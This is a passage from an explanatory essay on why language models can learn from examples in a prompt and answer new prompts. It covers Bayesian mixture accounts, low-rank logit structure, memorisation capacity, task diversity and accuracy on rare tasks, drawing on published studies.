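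Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden concept, which corresponds to the source in the mixture formula. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token in each. The concept behind short biographies, for instance, usually leads from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. From the lines about Einstein and Gandhi, it infers the concept behind short biographies and continues with a nationality.

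A list of examples is an odd document. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the whole prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed, because each example contains evidence for the right concept and each break between examples adds only a limited amount of misleading evidence. Suppose each example triples the odds of the right concept against a rival, and each break at most halves them. The odds then grow at least 1.5-fold per example, and more than 3,000-fold after 20 examples. With enough examples, the right concept outweighs all others, and the most probable answer is the best one possible.

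If two concepts are too similar for the examples to separate, the proof no longer applies, but the error is limited because similar concepts make similar predictions. Xie and colleagues show that the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer. The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the model matches the distribution of its training text exactly, that the right concept is among those in training, and that the separator between examples does not favour one concept much more than another.

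To test the theory, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. They used it to train small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. A four-layer transformer reached 60% and a 16-layer one reached 85%, both with 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50.

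The benefit of adding examples to the prompt depended on the training text. Extra examples did not help models trained on a single concept, which had nothing to infer, or models trained on random text that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Models also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, a case the theory does not cover.

The theory considers only the distribution of the training text, so it does not explain some of the other results. An LSTM and a 12-layer transformer predicted new text of the training kind about equally well, but the LSTM got 96% of the prompts right and the transformer 81%. Two networks can therefore fit the same mixture almost equally well and still respond differently to an unusual prompt. The experiment shows that inferring a hidden source can produce in-context learning, but because the artificial text is far simpler than real language,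 it does not show that large models learn from examples in this way.

### The model as a simulator

An informal version of the evidence account, from 2022, describes a language model as a simulator. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but are not part of it. The characters, conversations and documents in the output correspond to the things governed by these laws. The prompt sets up the initial situation, and sampling generates what happens next.

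A model's properties are distinct from those of the characters it produces. If a prompt reads like a quiz filled in by a careless pupil, wrong answers are accurate predictions, because the prompt gives most of the weight in the mixture formula to careless pupils. Those answers don't show that the model would also get the questions wrong after a prompt that reads like an answer key. A single test result therefore measures the model with a particular prompt, and another prompt may produce a better result.

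The comparison with physics fits less well where the prompt leaves details open. In a physical simulation, the narrator's age and the contents of the next room would have to be fixed from the start, but in a language model they can remain undecided until the text mentions them.

The comparison is less precise than the mathematical version because it does not specify how strongly a given clue should shift the probabilities, which makes it hard to disprove with measurements. It also describes an ideal predictor of the training text, which real models are not, especially after further training as assistants.

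### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

The mathematical version makes testable predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one about data whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin or patients in a drug trial. After giving the model a list of flips, researchers can read off its probability of heads for the next flip. They can also let the model generate more flips before they read off the probability. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so the average probability over many such runs should equal the original one. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

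Under Bayes' rule, inventing a coin flip according to the current prediction leaves the prediction for the next flip unchanged on average. Suppose all possible biases of the coin are equally likely at the start, and 7 of the first 10 flips are heads. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 8/12, or 66.7%. Inventing a head raises it to 9/13 (69.2%), and inventing a tail lowers it to 8/13 (61.5%). Since two in three invented flips are heads, the average is still 66.7%. If a model's average drifts from this value, the model is in effect learning from data it has made up, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

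They tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, and compared them with a Bayesian reference calculation.

| Data in the prompt | Invented data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Most models within the expected range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | More frequent deviations |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | Clear deviations in all models shown except GPT-3.5 |
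| 80 patients, described in words | 40 patients | Deviations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the prompt includes more coin flips. It shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, but at close to the required rate for Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3. The data were small and artificial, as they acknowledge, and the models are now old.

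Small errors could explain part of the drift in long runs. If a model departed from Bayes' rule at only 1% of its steps, 63% of runs with 100 steps would contain at least one departure. Falck and colleagues kept most of their runs short for this reason. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also treats Bayesian behaviour as an approximation that fails in long generations. It proposes filtering out generated data that departs from Bayesian behaviour.

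It is also unclear which Bayesian calculation a model should match. In one sense a language model always conditions correctly, because the chain rule holds for any next-token probabilities. The martingale test also requires that the order of the flips make no difference. But a list of heads and tails in a training text may come from a real coin, a person inventing it, or a program that produces a pattern. If all of these are possible, the order is evidence about the source, so Bayes' rule gives different predictions for different orders.

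Even in Xie and colleagues' artificial language, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Their theory treats the examples in a prompt as dependent on one another, so it allows for some effect of order. But defending the evidence account this way makes it harder to refute, because almost any effect of order would fit some collection of sources, and nobody has a list of the real ones.

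Another reply is to measure how much the departures from Bayes' rule matter. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, express them as extra surprisal. If the correct probability of heads is 66.7% and a model gives 60%, its average surprisal is 0.014 bits per flip above the minimum of 0.92. This difference is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A model can therefore fail an exact test of Bayes' rule and still predict almost as well as possible.

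Chlon and colleagues also compared models with a simpler method that uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. After three heads in three flips, this method gives heads a probability of 100%, whereas the Bayesian calculation above gives 80%. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially where the simpler method fails. They traced the unwanted effects of order to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position in the text.

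Other tests concern opinions in ordinary language, such as how probable a claim is after new evidence, and their results are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models came closer to Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge a case over three rounds of evidence. The large models' judgements correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but all models deviated from the rule, even when prompted to follow it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the most recent test, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

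These results are a reason not to trust a chat assistant to weigh evidence correctly, but they are weaker evidence against the mixture formula. People often misjudge evidence, and a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce their mistakes. Its next-token probabilities could follow the formula exactly even while the opinions in its output violated Bayes' rule. The coin-flip tests examine the formula more directly, and they suggest that it holds only approximately, and better over short sequences than long ones.

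### The prompt as a position

The evidence account leaves open how much information from the prompt affects the continuation. There are about 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, and each could in principle lead to an unrelated set of probabilities. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that a much shorter description of each prompt is enough to predict these probabilities fairly well.

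A model's predictions can be arranged in a large table, or matrix, with one row for each prompt. Each column stands for the beginning of a possible continuation paired with a possible next token, and the entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the beginning. The logits are shifted to average zero over the vocabulary, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With enough columns, a row contains everything needed to continue its prompt token by token.

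A tiny version with invented numbers has three prompts and only looks at the first word after them.

| Prompt | "onion" | "oven" | "blood" | "police" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a recipe | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Opening of a crime story | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opening of a story about a murdered cook | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The third row is half of the first plus half of the second, so given the first two rows, the weights 0.5 and 0.5 describe the third prompt. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built in this way. If a matrix with billions of rows had rank 1,000, each prompt would have a position made up of 1,000 numbers, which would describe the prompt completely as far as its continuations are concerned.

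This method adds up weighted logits, whereas the mixture formula averages probabilities, so the weights are not the probabilities of sources. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1 after the crime opening and 0.00001 after the recipe. An equal mixture gives it about 0.05. Adding half of each logit corresponds to the square root of 0.1 × 0.00001, or 0.001, before the softmax rescales all the words. With this method the word has to suit both prompts to some extent, while in a mixture it only has to suit one. The weights can also be negative, unlike probabilities.

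This position also differs from the vectors in the latent space, because Golowich and colleagues use only the model's outputs. For a single next token, the network's design guarantees a low rank, which cannot exceed the length of the final layer's vector (2,048 numbers in OLMo 2 1B). But the network computes a new vector after every further token, and the guarantee does not extend to longer continuations. A low rank across whole continuations therefore has to come from training.

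Even so, the two accounts have a similar structure. A Bayesian reader of text from a hidden Markov model can keep a list of the probabilities of the hidden states and update it by multiplying it by a matrix specific to each new token. Golowich and colleagues prove that a low-rank language model is equivalent to a process of almost the same form. This process also multiplies a short list of numbers by a matrix for each token, but the matrix may depend on the position in the text, the numbers need not be probabilities, and a softmax turns them into predictions for the next token.

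Prompts with similar rows tend to have similar content. The closest match to the opening of an article about an airstrip in Nigeria was a text about a Canadian air base with a runway. A text about a German submarine from the Second World War was closest to one about a German floatplane of the 1910s. Most of the ten pairs that Golowich and colleagues list make sense, though one matches airline deregulation with a Green party.

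### Why an exponent of one half is the dividing line

No real model has an exactly low rank, so a low-rank description can only be approximate. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns. Within one pattern, all rows are multiples of the same list of numbers, so once that list is known, a single number describes each prompt's row. The size of a pattern is its singular value. The best approximation with 500 numbers per prompt keeps the 500 largest patterns, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values it leaves out.

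Golowich and colleagues computed the singular values for about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. To save memory, they kept only 50 likely next tokens per continuation. The values followed a power law, in which the size of the i-th pattern is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was about 0.54 for the trained model OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most of the trained models, including one that is not a transformer. For OLMo-1b before training, it was only 0.37.

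The full matrix is far too large to compute, so what matters is how the approximation changes as the matrix grows. The squares of the singular values fall like 1/i^(2α). If α is above 0.5, the sum of these squares approaches a finite limit, and a fixed number of patterns always keeps a certain share of it. If α is 0.5 or less, the sum grows without limit, and the share of any fixed number of patterns shrinks towards zero. With an exact power law, the 500 largest patterns hold the following shares:

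| Number of patterns in the matrix | Exponent 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | Exponent 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76% | 42% |
| 1 million | 60% | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 44% | 0.4% |
| No limit | 39% | 0% |

An exponent just above the line still leaves a large remainder. If the matrix had no size limit, an exponent of 0.536 would require more than 40 trillion patterns to reach a share of 90%, which is still a large number, though far smaller than 10^250 prompts. The estimate is also sensitive to the exponent, which tended to fall slightly when Golowich and colleagues used larger sets of texts. They expect the power law to hold for the full matrix because smaller parts of their matrices followed almost the same one, but nobody can check this directly.

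They also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those from the approximation, because the share of squared logits does not directly measure the quality of the predictions. The divergence fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and it fell similarly for larger and smaller matrices. During training, the approximation error dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly, and why it does so is an open question.

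In a later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error of the logits for OLMo 2 1B falls slowly as the rank grows, in proportion to the rank to the power of about −0.1. Using ten times as many numbers per prompt reduces the error by only about a fifth, and halving it takes roughly 1,000 times as many. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a model of approximately low rank by querying its logits, but the guarantee requires the error to fall faster than it does in practice. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 imitation of a very small story-writing model, though the imitation's stories include nonsensical phrases, such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

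### Continuing a prompt from other prompts

If one row of the matrix is roughly a weighted sum of other rows, we should be able to continue a prompt by running the model on other prompts. Golowich and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1b on 50 target prompts from Wikipedia. For each target, they weighted 40,000 other Wikipedia fragments of 8 to 30 tokens so that the weighted sum of the fragments' rows came as close as possible to the target's row.

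To write a continuation, their program runs the model on all 40,000 fragments, adds up the logits with these weights, applies the softmax and draws a token. It then appends the token to every fragment and repeats. The model does not receive the target prompt at any of these steps. The program produced five continuations of 15 tokens for each target.

One target was the opening of an article about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma. It breaks off after "The station is", and the program continued it with "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP". The invented call signs are the kind of detail such an article would contain, although nothing about this station was in the model's input.

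In a harder version, the researchers shuffled all the tokens among the 40,000 fragments, which turned them into nonsense. They also calculated the weights from shuffled continuations. The results were worse, but most still drew on the content of the target. Two of the three continuations they print for the radio station mention Tulsa, a city in Oklahoma. The relations between prompts therefore do not depend on sensible continuations. In a separate comparison, they found that different trained models shared many of these relations.

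For both versions, they measured the KL divergence from the model's real predictions and did the same for three alternatives. The first used weights that matched only the first token after the target. Its texts usually began well but soon went wrong, so the weights need to match longer continuations. The second was the model itself with only the last five tokens visible, and the third was the same model at an earlier stage of training. The weighted sums came closer to the real predictions than all three, even with the nonsense fragments.

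The target's content reached the output through the weights. To calculate them, the researchers had to run the model on the target, followed by thousands of continuations. The experiment therefore does not show that unrelated prompts contain the information in the target. The researchers expect that a different model could supply the weights, since models share many of the relations between prompts, but they had not tried it.

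The description was also long, since 40,000 weights are far more numbers than a 30-token prompt contains. The outputs were only 15 tokens long, and the predictions generally improved towards the end, probably because later tokens depend more on the preceding words of the continuation, which the model did receive. The study used only small open models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Whether the same structure exists in the largest current models, or lasts over pages of text, remains untested.

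## Why can a model answer a prompt nobody has written before?

A prompt can be evidence about a kind of text, or have a position among other prompts, even if nobody has written it before. But the model still needs good probabilities for what comes next, and training has adjusted them only on other texts. The fact that models often manage this supports a conclusion about what they have learned:

1. Most prompts longer than a sentence or two are new, because there are far more ordinary passages than any corpus can hold.
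2. Language models often answer such prompts convincingly.
3. A table that stored the training text and looked up each prompt in it would have nothing to return.
4. The model must therefore have learned regularities that also hold for texts outside its training data.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else can explain the convincing answers. Luck can't, since nearly all possible strings are gibberish. The prompt can't fully explain them either, though it often contains part of the answer. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a letter supplies the letter, but nothing in it shows which sentences can be cut, and a model that had learned nothing about letters could at best copy it.

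The argument also doesn't prove that a model's answers are correct. For example, a model can write a convincing summary of a novel that doesn't exist. The regularities it has learned could concern style, facts or methods of calculation, and finding out which takes experiments.

### What a table of counts can do

An n-gram counter is the simplest lookup table for text. To predict a word from the two words before it, the counter divides two counts:

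P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Suppose "cat is" occurs 50 times in a corpus, and the next word is "walking" 5 of those times. A model that only counts words gives "walking" a probability of 10% after "cat is". If "dog is" occurs 20 times but is never followed by "walking", the model gives "walking" a probability of zero after "dog is". By the chain rule, every sentence containing "dog is walking" then has a probability of zero. If a pair of words never occurs in the corpus, the model can't compute a probability for the next word, because it would have to divide zero by zero.

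Longer contexts make the problem worse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table for runs of ten words would need about 10^50 numbers (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*).

Engineers avoided the zeros by falling back on shorter contexts. An interpolated trigram model, a standard method at the time, takes a weighted average of four estimates: the word's frequency after the last two words, its frequency after the last word alone, its overall frequency, and an equal share for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the first estimate has a weight of one half, and the other three together contribute 0.0006, which is the same for both animals because those estimates depend at most on the word "is". "Walking" then has a probability of 0.0506 after "cat is" and 0.0006 after "dog is". The probability for dogs is no longer zero, but the model still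 makes walking more than 80 times as likely for cats, because it cannot apply what the corpus contains about one animal to the other.

A model that looks back only two words can also write new texts. Bengio and colleagues describe this as gluing together short, overlapping pieces of the corpus, and Shannon produced his samples in much the same way. His line about a frontal attack on an English writer was probably new, but it wouldn't make sense as a reply to any prompt. New text alone is therefore weak evidence of learning. A long answer that fits a new prompt throughout still needs explaining, because this kind of model can't produce one.

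### How a sentence about a cat informs others about a dog

Training makes the sentences in the corpus more probable, and some of the added probability must go to sentences outside it. "The cat is walking in the bedroom", an example from Bengio and colleagues, has seven words. With a vocabulary of 17,000, there are about 119,000 ways to change one of them, and nearly all produce nonsense, so spreading the probability evenly over the results would waste most of it. It should go to sentences like "A dog was running in a room", even though six of the seven words are different.

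In the 2003 paper's remedy, each word in the vocabulary gets a feature vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. A neural network then computes the probability of each possible next word from the vectors of the preceding words. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together to make the actual next words more probable.

A toy version with two features per word illustrates the effect. Suppose the logit of "sleeps" is 4 times the first feature of the preceding word minus 2 times its second feature. The program now processes the text "the cat sleeps" and raises the first weight from 4 to 4.5. (It would slightly adjust the other numbers too.)

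| Preceding word | Features | Logit of "sleeps" before | Logit of "sleeps" after | Change in odds against any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.85 | × 1.57 |
| dog | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.80 | 3.20 | × 1.49 |
| treaty | 0.0, 0.9 | −1.80 | −1.80 | × 1.00 |

Training on the text raised the probability of "sleeps" after "dog" almost as much as after "cat", even though the text didn't mention a dog. The probability of "sleeps" after "treaty" didn't change. An n-gram counter would have added 1 to its count for "cat sleeps" and left the counts for other animals unchanged.

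The word vectors start out random. Because "cat" and "dog" occur before many of the same words, such as "sleeps", "eats" and "ran", training pushes their vectors in similar directions, without anyone having to specify that cats and dogs are similar. The network is also a smooth function, so a small difference between two vectors makes only a small difference to the probabilities.

These effects multiply within a sentence. In the bedroom example, six of the seven words have an obvious substitute: "a" for "the" (twice), "dog" for "cat", "was" for "is", "running" for "walking" and "room" for "bedroom". Two choices in each of six places make 64 sentences, and the one in the corpus raises the probability of them all. Ten choices in each place would make a million sentences.

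Bengio and colleagues compared their network with the best n-gram models of the time by measuring perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. After training on 800,000 words from a mixed collection of English texts, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312 on new text, and the network had 276. Averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model lowered it to 252, about 0.3 bits per word better than the best n-gram model. The network's predictions also improved when it could use four preceding words instead of two, while the n-gram models' did not. On 14 million words of news, the gain was smaller (109 against 117), and training took about three weeks on 40 processors.

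The gain was too small to impress users, but the number of values in the network grew only linearly with vocabulary size and context length, whereas the full table grows exponentially with context length. This made much longer contexts possible in principle.

The network gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a passage about a river as in one about a loan. Its designers recognised this as a weakness for words with several meanings. A transformer also starts with one vector per token, but each of its layers computes new vectors from the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bank" can have a different vector for each meaning, and the similarity between vectors can reflect how a word is used in a particular passage.

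### Recombining learned patterns

Word similarity explains how a model can handle a familiar sentence pattern with different words, but new prompts also differ from old texts in structure. The linguist Zellig Harris argued that English has a small number of basic sentence forms, and that well-defined transformations turn these into all other sentences. The same rules turn "The landlord repaired the roof" or "The dentist repaired the tooth" into a question, a denial or a prediction.

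Larger transformations apply to whole texts. A writer can move a story to the past tense, rename its characters, make a complaint angrier or retell a quarrel from the other side. Suppose someone asks for a vegan version of an obscure regional stew. The corpus may contain only the ordinary recipe for that stew, but it contains thousands of other dishes in both versions. In the vegan versions, oil replaces butter, beans replace meat, and the cooking times change. A model that has learned this transformation can apply it to a stew that nobody has adapted before.

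A thousand kinds of text, a thousand subjects and a hundred tones make 100 million combinations. A corpus could contain each of these 2,100 parts many times and still lack most of the combinations. But the parts affect each other. A limerick about tax law has to fit its legal content into five short lines, so the model also needs to have learned how form constrains content.

Harris's theory describes language, and a network may produce the same results without storing anything like a list of transformations. The program that continued the article about the Oklahoma radio station, for example, used only weighted sums of logits.

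### Why training favours patterns over storage

Training adjusts a model to make each next token in its corpus more probable, and a model that stored the corpus word for word would do this perfectly. Large models don't store the whole corpus, partly because they lack the capacity.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 has a surprisal of 64 × 11, or 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence a surprisal of only 100 bits, it must have stored 604 bits of information about that sequence. Adding up these differences over all training sequences gives the total amount stored.

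The models stored small sets of sequences completely. With larger sets, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), so a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 of these sequences. Doubling the computer memory used for each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The exact figure depends on the method. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits, which it describes as what the models achieved, not an upper limit. Either lower figure would strengthen the case against storage.

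A current model can store only a small fraction of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen3 8B, can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.0008 bits for each of the 36 trillion tokens in its training corpus. English text carries between 2.4 and 6.2 bits per token, so the corpus exceeds the model's capacity by a factor of several thousand. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter was measured on models with at most 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than Qwen3 8B has, but even if it were ten times too low, the model's capacity would be far too small to hold the corpus.

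The same numbers explain why training favours storing patterns and frequently repeated passages over passages that occur once. Filling the whole network with passages that each occur once would lower the average loss by at most 0.0008 bits per token. A pattern that lowers it by just 0.01 bits per token, such as subject-verb agreement, has about twelve times the effect. Patterns also take up capacity, but they reduce the loss wherever they apply. A passage that occurs 100,000 times in the corpus, such as a standard software licence, is worth storing for the same reason.

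Morris and colleagues also observed models shift from memorizing passages to learning patterns. They repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicate passages. Models trained on very little text could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions for new text got worse, then improved rapidly once the text exceeded that capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store information that passages share, which also helps it predict new ones. The timing of the improvement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

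### How varied the training has to be

A large corpus could still be too uniform to teach a model anything beyond the tasks in it. This is hard to test with real text because nobody can list the tasks in a web corpus. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore trained small transformers on a mathematical exercise in which they controlled every task.

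Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and one output. The output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, plus random noise. In a version with two weights, 3 and −1, the inputs 2 and 1 would give an output of about 5. To predict the output for a new set of inputs, the model has to work out the weights from the examples. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different weight lists in training from a handful to about a million, then tested the models on lists that had not appeared in training.

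They compared each model with two ideal predictors. For the first, the only candidates for the hidden weights are those from the training tasks, and it averages over these according to how well they fit the examples. This is the mixture formula with the training tasks as sources, and no predictor can do better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, treats all possible weights as candidates and is the best predictor for new tasks.

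Models trained on up to 64 tasks behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the models towards the first predictor and made them worse at new tasks, while above it, more examples made them better. Models above the threshold solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, even though behaving like the first predictor would have given them a lower training loss.

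This changes the evidence account, because a model that followed the mixture formula exactly, with only the sources in its training data, could not have solved the new tasks. Above the threshold, the models behaved as if the mixture also included sources that were not in that data.

The model needed few tasks compared with the number possible. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights in each task from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, while the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. A smaller network crossed the threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which fits the idea that a model with less capacity starts using general methods after fewer tasks.

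*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the threshold as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A predictor that memorises the training tasks nearly always has lower loss on them than one that generalises, but it becomes more complex with every task. The paper proposes that transformers are biased towards simple solutions at first, and move to a more complex one only after the difference in loss has accumulated for long enough. With few tasks, this happens early, and a model that had begun to generalise switches to memorising. As the number of tasks grows, the time required rises so steeply that training ends before the switch. The threshold would therefore depend on the length of training as well as the variety of tasks.

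Raventós and colleagues think their result may mean that models can solve many language tasks that differ considerably from anything in the corpus, but they note that nobody knows how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. All the tasks in their experiment also belong to one family, so a new list of weights is a new case of a familiar problem, much as a limerick about tax law is for a model trained on limericks and tax law. The experiment does not test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

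### Where answers get worse

If a model's abilities come from predicting text, they should be weaker where text gave it little practice. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from the training objective and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose pairs of tasks that are about equally hard but differ in how often they occur on the web. These are the results for GPT-4:

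| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | × 9/5, + 32 | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Write a sentence in a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | Boar Etruscan | 13% |
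| Sort numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many matching pairs of numbers. In a large web corpus, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber those of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, while ascending and descending order are about equally frequent. Accuracy differed greatly between the two orders for sorting words, but hardly at all for sorting numbers, which served as a control.

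GPT-4 could reliably decode only three of the 25 possible letter shifts: 1, 3 and 13. These are also the three most common on the web, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide things like spoilers. A person who understood the method could decode a shift of 2 as easily as 1 or 3, so in this case the model had learned something much narrower than the general rule.

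The play languages are a small test of combining a known skill with something new. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay". McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which does the same but adds "uv". Even with an example sentence, GPT-4 got 13% of sentences right in Boar Etruscan, a third as many as in Pig Latin. The language didn't exist before the experiment, so the skill did carry over to the new ending, though unreliably.

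The probability of the correct answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For one message with the rarer shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even for reversing a list of words, which requires no decoding, accuracy fell from 97% to 53% when the answer was improbable.

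Bayes' rule gives a possible reason. If the network's decoding is unreliable, the coded message is only partial evidence about the answer, and the prior probability of each sentence still matters. Suppose the correct sentence fits the message 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence is then 5 times as probable as the correct one. If the decoding were exact, no wrong sentence would fit, and the prior would make no difference.

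These results are from 2023, and newer systems do much better on the same tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. GPT-4 had scored 3% on forming words from second letters. o1 scored 99.9%, compared with 100% for first letters, and it also did as well on the other rare versions as on the common ones. One likely reason is that a chain of reasoning can break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps. Decoding a whole message with a shift of 12 is rare, but each letter can be decoded by counting back twelve places in the alphabet.

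But the effects had not disappeared. Decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, which makes sorting harder, o1 was again better at alphabetical than at reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and the letter task, even where it got nearly everything right. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't judge probability, such as a module that runs code, which could shift letters equally well in probable and improbable sentences.

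The prompt can also make up for some of the difference. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that automatically generates detailed instructions for a task. For letter ciphers, these instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a count runs past the end of the alphabet. They did not help every model, though. With a shift of 10, accuracy rose for Llama 3.1 405B but fell for GPT-4o. Where better instructions help, the model has evidently already learned the necessary steps, but the plain request does not make them likely enough.

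Several generations of reasoning models have followed o1-preview, so its percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use now. The explanation doesn't depend on those percentages, because it predicts where a model will make mistakes if it makes any. A test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't confirm or refute it, which is why McCoy and colleagues had to make the tasks harder to see the differences in o1's accuracy.

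### Could close variants have been in the data?

Answering a prompt that is new word for word may not take much learning, because the corpus may contain the same request in slightly different words, along with a suitable reply.

Many new prompts are surely only slightly different from passages in the training corpus, because people often want the same things. But this can't be true in general unless "slightly different" is defined very loosely. At 3 bits per token, each 50-token passage in a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^31 variants to cover all the typical passages. That is equivalent to more than four interchangeable options at every one of its 50 tokens, or about forty at 6.2 bits per token.

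Two passages can then differ in nearly every word and still count as variants. To use one to answer the other, a model has to work out which differences leave the reply unchanged and how the rest should alter it. The original argument was meant to establish that a model can do this for passages it has never seen.

Raventós and colleagues tested a similar objection in an experiment where the training tasks were known exactly. The objection was that the network might have memorised the tasks imprecisely, so that each one also covered its close neighbours. They built a predictor that works this way by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The trained network still did better than this predictor. Once it had trained on 32,768 tasks, it also matched ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks and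 far from both.

For ordinary text, the evidence is less direct. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large amounts of deduplicated text, the models could complete training passages word for word about as often as passages they had not been trained on. An exact completion therefore need not come from a stored copy. But deduplication does not remove paraphrases, so some of the unseen passages may have closely resembled training passages.

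The sceptic was largely right about GPT-4 and the letter ciphers. The model succeeded with three well-known shifts and failed with the other 22, as one would expect if it depends on similar examples. How far a model's learning extends beyond its examples differs from task to task, so success on one kind of new prompt doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Is "it generalises" only a new name for the fact?

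Saying that a model has learned regularities explains why it can answer new prompts only if we also specify how a regularity carries over from one text to another and when this fails. Saying that the model "generalises" just restates the question, because generalisation means making good predictions on texts outside the training data.

In the mechanism Bengio and colleagues describe, training on a sentence about a sleeping cat also makes "sleeps" more likely after "dog", because the same weights process both words and their vectors are close. If the vectors were far apart, or each word had its own weights, the sentence about the cat would have no such effect.

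The other findings add conditions that the word "generalises" does not imply. A model large enough to store all its training data can do so and still predict new text badly. A model trained on too few tasks gets worse at new tasks when it has more examples of the old ones. McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction about rare tasks from the training objective, and it would have failed for a system that simply understood the instructions.

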